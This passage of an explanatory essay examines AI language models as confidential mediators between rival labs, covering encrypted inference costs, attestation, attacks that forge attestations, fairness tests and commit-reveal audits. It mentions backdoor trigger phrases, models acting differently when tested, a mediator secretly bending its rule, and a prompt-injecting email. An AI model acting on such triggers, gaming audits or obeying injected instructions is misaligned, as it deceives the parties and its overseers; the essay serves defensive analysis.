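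Delays make the task harder because the parties can't tell whether a silent party is refusing to answer or its message is late. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) showed that more than 4k + 4t parties can replace a mediator without relying on punishments, even if messages can take any length of time to arrive. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proved that no lower threshold works in general. With one potential cheat, that means five parties instead of four. If the parties accept a small chance of error, more than 3k + 3t are enough.

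### Limits of a joint protocol

The protocols in these results replace a mediator that gives advice, but not one that acts. A recommendation to slow down still has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma. The laboratories would need something outside the protocol to bind them to the result, such as a contract or hardware that obeys only instructions they have jointly approved.

A protocol also can't make the parties' inputs true. Suppose three firms each hold a 0 or a 1 and want to know whether the total is odd. A firm that enters the wrong number reverses the answer for everyone, but can correct it privately because it knows it lied. Abraham and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that even a trusted mediator could not get honest inputs here. Likewise, a buyer and a supplier that bargain through a protocol have the same reasons to misstate their figures as before, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's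 limit still applies. Signatures from an outside source can help. If a cloud provider signed each laboratory's computing records, the protocol could reject altered ones without revealing their contents to the other laboratory.

The parties must also specify the whole rule before they start. Nobody has written a complete rule for deciding whether a training run is routine maintenance. The parties could instead agree to run a particular language model with fixed instructions, since a model is also a calculation. They would have to accept the model's mistakes, and secrecy would make some of them harder to catch. If one laboratory hid an instruction to the model in its evidence, the other could not object because it could not read the evidence.

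### The cost of running a language model in secret

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use cryptography to hide a language model's inputs, the model itself or both. The largest model run with conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Das and colleagues estimate that a model with 70 billion parameters would take minutes to hours to process each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word.

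Smaller models are faster but still slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. A model with 8 billion parameters took 94.5 seconds to read 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words of evidence, on one H100 (a powerful AI chip) and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times don't include writing a reply. In this set-up, one client holds the decryption key, so two rivals would have to split it between them.

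*FuseFSS* (2026) instead divides the work between two servers. BERT-large, a much smaller and older model, processed 128 tokens in about 3 seconds. The servers exchanged 2.4 gigabytes of data and needed 37 gigabytes of keys, prepared in advance for that single run.

Generating text takes even longer. According to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), two earlier systems took about five and eight minutes to generate each token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 200-token ruling would take between 17 and 27 hours. Two laboratories might accept that delay for a monthly decision about a slowdown, but a company with thousands of suppliers could not. The laboratories would also be relying on a model far weaker than their own.

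Most of the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed assume that the parties follow the protocol and cheat only by trying to learn more than they should. Rivals might also send false messages, and protecting against that adds considerable overhead.

Keeping a model's inputs secret takes much more computation than verifying that the model ran correctly. *Maverick* (2026) describes a method for checking that a remote computer has run a model correctly. If the inputs were not hidden, a laptop and a desktop computer could use a 400-billion-parameter model at 7 to 33 tokens per second. Two firms that have both seen a disputed contract could therefore get a verified ruling on it from a large model at a practical speed.

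If the evidence must stay secret, each party could use its own model to reduce its documents to a few figures, and the parties could run only a short rule jointly. This would take little computation, but each party would control its model's output. The other option is to run the mediator on secure hardware, which slows a model by less than 7 per cent but requires the parties to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

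## Checking that an AI mediator keeps its commitments

Joint encrypted computation is too slow for two laboratories that want a capable language model to mediate between them. They can run the model on one machine instead, but each laboratory then has to establish that the machine is running the agreed program, that the program treats both sides as promised, and that it followed its rule in the dispute at hand.

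### Which program is running

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. It isolates a program from the machine's other software, including software that the machine's owner controls, and encrypts the program's memory. It can also produce an attestation, which is signed evidence of which program it is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* sets out how a party can check this evidence:

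1. The party sends the machine a new random number.
2. The processor computes a hash of the mediator's program. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that the hardware protects.
4. The party checks the signature with a public key from the manufacturer. It also checks that the random number is its own, which rules out an old attestation, and that the fingerprint matches the agreed program.

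The party then encrypts its confidential information and sends it. If the mediator is a language model, the fingerprint has to cover the model's parameters and standing instructions as well as the code that runs it.

The parties also depend on the software that starts the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of a company that uses this hardware, points out that Google publishes this software for its protected machines without the source code. A customer can confirm that the machine runs the software Google intended, but cannot easily find out what that software does.

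A party must also be sure that it sends its secrets to the machine it checked. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can let a party verify a genuine machine and then divert its data to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

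### When a rival controls the machine

This hardware mainly protects customers who rent computers from a cloud company. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains that the design assumes whoever houses the machine won't attack it physically. A laboratory that hosted a mediator for itself and a rival would have a strong reason to attack the machine.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a home-made device between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it stores, but identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. By matching patterns in the traffic, the researchers recovered a key that Intel's attestations rely on and could then sign false ones. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for AI chips by borrowing an attestation from another computer, while their own workload ran unprotected.

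In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a smaller device that silently blocks selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker has prepared. They used it to give a malicious program the fingerprint of a legitimate one.

Other attacks need no tampering with the memory hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes BadFuse, an attack on AMD's Milan processors. These processors derive their signing keys from a 256-bit secret stored in fuses, which software can alter but not read. One way to recover the secret is to set each bit to 1 in turn, restarting the machine each time. If the signing key changes, the bit was 0; otherwise it was already 1. An attacker who knows the secret can sign attestations for any version of the processor's internal software, including the latest.

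In November, researchers at ETH Zurich made public Mior, an attack on a newer AMD chip. They interfered with the chip during startup so that it failed to set up part of the table that protects its memory. They could then copy a harmless program's fingerprint into a malicious one, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

All four attacks produced false attestations or the means to sign them:

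| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Intel | Physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment |
| DDRop | Intel | One brief visit to install a $159 device, and control of the machine's software |
| BadFuse | AMD Milan | Control of the machine's software, including its start-up software |
| Mior | AMD Zen 5 | The same, and a plug-in device such as a graphics card |

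AMD has released a fix for Mior, although server makers were not due to receive part of it until December. Intel has said it cannot fix the memory encryption in existing chips with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect attacks like theirs to remain possible. Both companies consider such physical attacks outside what the hardware is meant to resist.

If laboratory A hosts the mediator, B should therefore treat a valid attestation as weak evidence, because A could run an altered mediator that passes B's checks. Attestation is stronger evidence when the machine is in a guarded data centre whose owner has no stake in the dispute. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only specific processors known to be in secure locations. Intel has also published a standard that lets a host sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, though the essay on physical integrity says the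 tools for this had not yet been released.

Guarding the building where a mediator runs does not protect it from the government of that country. The same essay notes that the United States can demand records from a cloud company and forbid it to tell the customer, which would matter to a foreign state considering a mediator hosted there.

Running copies of the mediator with several hosts makes its output more reliable, because the parties can tell that something is wrong if one copy gives a different answer. But it also makes confidential information less safe, because the information could leak from any host that holds it.

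### Negotiating inside secure hardware

Some rivals may still find the hardware useful. An inventor has to describe an idea in order to sell it, but an investor who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each side send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, where the inventor's agent can describe the idea in full. If the agents agree on a price, the hardware releases the idea and the payment. Otherwise, it deletes everything. Two laboratories could explore the terms of a slowdown in the same way, without learning each other's plans if the talks failed.

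Stephenson and colleagues also estimate how valuable a secret such a system can protect. Suppose an attacker can recover the secret only if k hardware providers collude, each provider's breach has an independent chance p of detection, and each colluding provider pays a penalty C if anyone detects the breach. Collusion does not pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

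If p is 0.5 and C is $10 million, one provider can protect a secret worth $10 million, while a system that exposes the secret only if three providers collude can protect a secret worth $210 million. But a language model has to read the whole secret to reason about it. Unless the providers use slow joint computation, they must bring the pieces of the secret together on one machine, and an attacker needs to break into only that machine.

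Hardware that reliably deletes information lets a mediator make a kind of commitment that no human can. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out that an auctioneer that verifiably forgets the losing bids cannot exploit them later. But deleting a mediator's records also prevents an auditor from checking a dispute. And a mediator that forgets that talks failed cannot refuse to reopen them, so it should at least record that the two parties have already used it.

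Most of this work is still at the design stage, though major cloud companies already rent out hardware that can run large models in protected form. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a working prototype that answers questions about private documents and finds what several parties' private records have in common. Because a model on secure hardware can still reveal one party's information in its answers to another, the researchers trained the model to resist requests for such information and added a monitor that rewrites answers containing sensitive information. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) had earlier proposed the general idea, and required that the model retain nothing between uses. *NDAI Agreements* is a theoretical model.

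AI agents may also fail to use the protection that secure hardware offers. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer an investor's questions about an invention. They varied what they told the models about running in secure hardware, though none of the models actually did. A judge model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 to 1.

| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
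|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in secure hardware | 0.45 |
| It is in secure hardware, and the attestation is valid | 0.47 |
| It is in secure hardware, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

A failed attestation made every model more guarded. A valid one had mixed effects, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealing much more than it had after the bare claim and GPT-4o revealing much less. The bare claim changed average disclosure more than the attestation meant to support it did. A laboratory should not leave its agent to judge the attestation. Ordinary software can check it and give the agent the secret only if the check succeeds.

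### Whether the agreed program is fair

A valid fingerprint shows that the machine is running the model the laboratories agreed on. The fingerprint will be just as valid if the developer trained the model to favour one of the laboratories.

The laboratories can look for such a bias by running each test dispute twice, with their names swapped the second time. A fair mediator should side with the same position both times. Suppose they run 400 disputes this way, and in 30 of them the mediator sides with the same name both times, favouring A in 22 and B in 8. If the mediator had no preference between the names, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2 per cent of the time.

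Swapping the laboratories' names will not reveal every bias. The model may recognise a laboratory from its technical methods, or it may favour whichever side has more computing power. To detect the second kind of bias, the testers would have to swap the laboratories' circumstances as well.

Another kind of test uses disputes with known right answers. A mediator that has seen the supplier's cost of 60 should never tell the buyer that the supplier cannot go below 85. A training run that uses twice the permitted computing power should count as a breach, whoever runs it. Such tests can catch false statements and gross errors, but a biased mediator could pass them all and still favour one side whenever the right answer was debatable.

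The number of tests also limits what the laboratories can learn from them. If a mediator makes no errors in 1,000 randomly chosen disputes, the laboratories can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on similar disputes is below 0.3 per cent. Such a result offers no protection against a developer that trained the model to respond to a secret phrase. Random tests would almost certainly never include the phrase, but the developer could use it in every real dispute.

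A model may also behave differently if it recognises it is being tested. Auditors would probably use developer interfaces, where the self-preference described earlier disappeared. Bottazzi and Park's models also changed their behaviour because of one sentence about where they were running. Both experiments show that cues about the setting can change what a model does, though neither shows a model deliberately hiding a bias from auditors. Auditors can make tests more like real use by replaying past disputes with the names swapped, or by mixing test cases with live ones.

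*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside secure hardware, so that others can verify the results without seeing the model or any sensitive test data. Each laboratory could contribute secret test disputes, and the attestation would show that the model that passed these tests was the same one that later mediated.

### A small rule proved correct

For a short rule, the parties can replace testing with a proof that covers every case. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small trusted program checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an untrusted AI system wrote the proof (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026).

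In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras used Lean to verify a program that takes binding declarations from AI agents before they act. The proof shows that, in assurance games, an agent never does worse by declaring cooperation than by declaring defection, and sometimes does better. Joint cooperation is also the only Nash equilibrium for which no other outcome is better for everyone.

In the laboratories' assurance game, A and B each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. Suppose a program slows both down if both declare "cooperate", and otherwise has both race. If B declares "cooperate", A gets 3 by also declaring "cooperate" and 1 by declaring "defect". If B declares "defect", A gets 1 whatever it declares.

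Ondras's result depends on several assumptions:

- All the agents must act through the program. A laboratory with a second, undeclared data centre could get around it.
- The agents' payoffs must have the structure of an assurance game. The theorem does not cover a laboratory that would rather race alone.
- The program's source of information must be truthful. Ondras writes this condition into the proof and gives an example of a source that fails it.
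- Something must show that the verified program is the one running. Ondras only sketches how hardware attestation could do this.

Any such proof has similar limits. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) points out that Lean checks whether the conclusions follow from the definitions and assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold in a real system.

### Auditing a rule that uses chance

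Even when a fair program is running on the right machine, someone could alter its recommendation or repeat the calculation until it comes out differently. This tampering is hardest to detect when the rule involves chance, as with the mediator that should walk out on two strong parties half the time.

Suppose the mediator actually walks out only 30 per cent of the time, to get more settlements. A weak party would then expect 0.4875 from claiming to be strong and 0.4375 from being honest, so the rule would no longer keep weak parties honest.

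An auditor could count how often the mediator walked out on two strong parties. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest mediator and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching one whose true rate is 0.3. The number of cases needed is

[(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7)) / (0.5 − 0.3)]² ≈ 47.

Only one dispute in four involves two strong parties, so the auditor needs about 190 disputes. Smaller departures take far longer to detect:

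| True walk-out rate | Cases with two strong parties | Disputes in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 47 | About 190 |
| 0.40 | 194 | About 780 |
| 0.45 | 783 | About 3,100 |

Two laboratories or two states will never have that many.

The auditor also needs to see the confidential reports. Without them, it would know only how often the mediator walked out overall. If half the parties are strong, an honest mediator should walk out in 12.5 per cent of disputes, and one that cheats as described should walk out in 7.5 per cent. But an honest mediator would also walk out in about 7.5 per cent of disputes if only 39 per cent of the parties were strong, so the auditor could not tell whether the mediator was cheating or fewer parties were strong than expected.

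Even the right average would not prove good conduct. A mediator could walk out half the time overall while choosing which pairs to abandon.

### Fixing the draw in advance

The parties can avoid this statistical problem by making the mediator's random choices checkable:

1. Before the dispute, the mediator picks a long random number, called a seed, and publishes its hash. The hash does not reveal the seed, but the mediator can no longer change it unnoticed.
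2. Each party privately submits its report and a random number of its own.
3. The program combines the seed and the two numbers by a published formula into a draw between 0 and 1, which decides what the mediator does.
4. After the dispute, the mediator shows an auditor the seed, the numbers and the reports, and the auditor repeats the calculation.

The mediator fixes the seed before seeing the parties' numbers, and the parties choose their numbers without knowing the seed, so none of them can steer the draw. But if the mediator secretly told A the seed and B's number, A could choose its own number to get the draw it wanted. Each party should therefore publish a hash of its number before either submits one.

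The auditor can now check a single dispute with certainty instead of estimating a rate from 190. If there are many disputes, the auditor can check a random sample. Suppose the mediator broke its rule in 5 of 100 disputes. An auditor who checks 20 of the 100 has a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, and checking 45 raises the chance to 95 per cent. The mediator must commit to all its records before anyone knows which ones the auditor will open. *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, an unsigned draft, describes a system like this in which a public source of randomness picks the sample.

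The parties must not see the draw while they are deciding whether to settle, so publishing every draw immediately for transparency would undermine the mediator's rule. Suppose the mediator ends mediation between two strong parties if the draw is below 0.5, and recommends 0.7 for the strong party in an unequal pair if the draw is below 0.625. A strong party that is offered half and learns that the draw was 0.8 can work out that it would have received the same offer whether its rival was strong or weak. It then expects 0.525 from fighting, more than the half it was offered, and refuses the settlement.

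### Proofs that keep the reports secret

The auditor in this scheme still reads the confidential reports, so the parties have to trust the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof can remove that need. Each party publishes a cryptographic commitment to its report, which hides the report but prevents anyone from changing it later. The mediator then proves that the committed reports, the seed and the parties' numbers produce its recommendation under the published rule. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the reports or the draw.

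An auctioneer could use the same method to prove that the second-highest bid it announced was one a bidder had committed to. But it could still invent a bidder unless the parties could verify identities.

Such a proof is much easier to produce for a short rule than for a language model. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites a system that takes about 120 seconds to prove one full run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes a check that needs less computation, in which someone runs the model again on the same inputs and proves only that enough characters in the two outputs match, without revealing either output. Allowing small differences would be risky in a mediation, because changing a price from 75 to 85 changes only one character. The parties should require prices, dates and limits to match exactly.

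A zero-knowledge proof does not stop the mediator from telling one party what the other reported. Secure hardware can help prevent that, so the two methods complement each other. In *zk-Agreements* (2025), a program inside a trusted execution environment evaluates a private agreement and publishes proofs or commitments without revealing the terms. If a rival broke into the hardware hosting a mediator with this design, it could learn the other side's secrets, but it could not make the mediator prove a result that violated the rule.

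### Separating drafting from deciding

The parties have less to verify if the language model has a smaller role. For example, the model can suggest terms or interpret evidence while the decision follows from a short public rule.

| Design | What the parties still need to check |
|---|---|
| A language model decides | Which model ran, whether it is fair, and whether each ruling came from it |
| A language model interprets evidence and a rule decides | Whether the model interprets evidence fairly, and whether the rule was followed |
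| A language model drafts proposals and a rule chooses | Whether the drafts omit good options, and whether the rule was followed |
| A rule decides on figures from the parties | Whether the rule is suitable, and whether it was followed |

Some working examples already divide the task this way. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a project in which language models negotiated agreements and wrote them as programs on a blockchain, which then enforced the terms automatically.

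*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further by requiring an AI agent to prove that each action respects a contract before taking it. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that sets a budget of 2,000 euros, allows the agent to send a passport only to the consulate, and requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, it cannot prove that the hotel meets the rating requirement, so the booking fails. When a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the same check stops it. The checking program can block both actions without detecting the conflict of interest or the trick.

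A similar contract could stop a mediator from sending one laboratory's figures to the other or from approving a training run above a fixed limit. The parties would still have to trust the checking program, its description of the outside world and the secure hardware it runs on, despite the weaknesses described above.

Judgement is harder to remove, because no formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore let the parties name an "expert", such as a particular language model with fixed instructions, whose verdict counts as true under the contract. The program records the first verdict, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. But if the expert is biased, the outcome will be unfair even though every proof that relies on its verdict is valid.

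A model that only drafts proposals can also influence the result. Suppose it suggests prices of 62, 64 and 66 for the shipment that costs the supplier 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer, and a public rule picks the middle one. The rule works correctly and both agents gain, but the buyer gets 36 of the 40 in total gains. The parties could prevent this by letting each side add proposals and using a rule that divides the gains more evenly. But such a rule depends on the supplier's cost and the buyer's value, and each side has reason to misstate its own figure.
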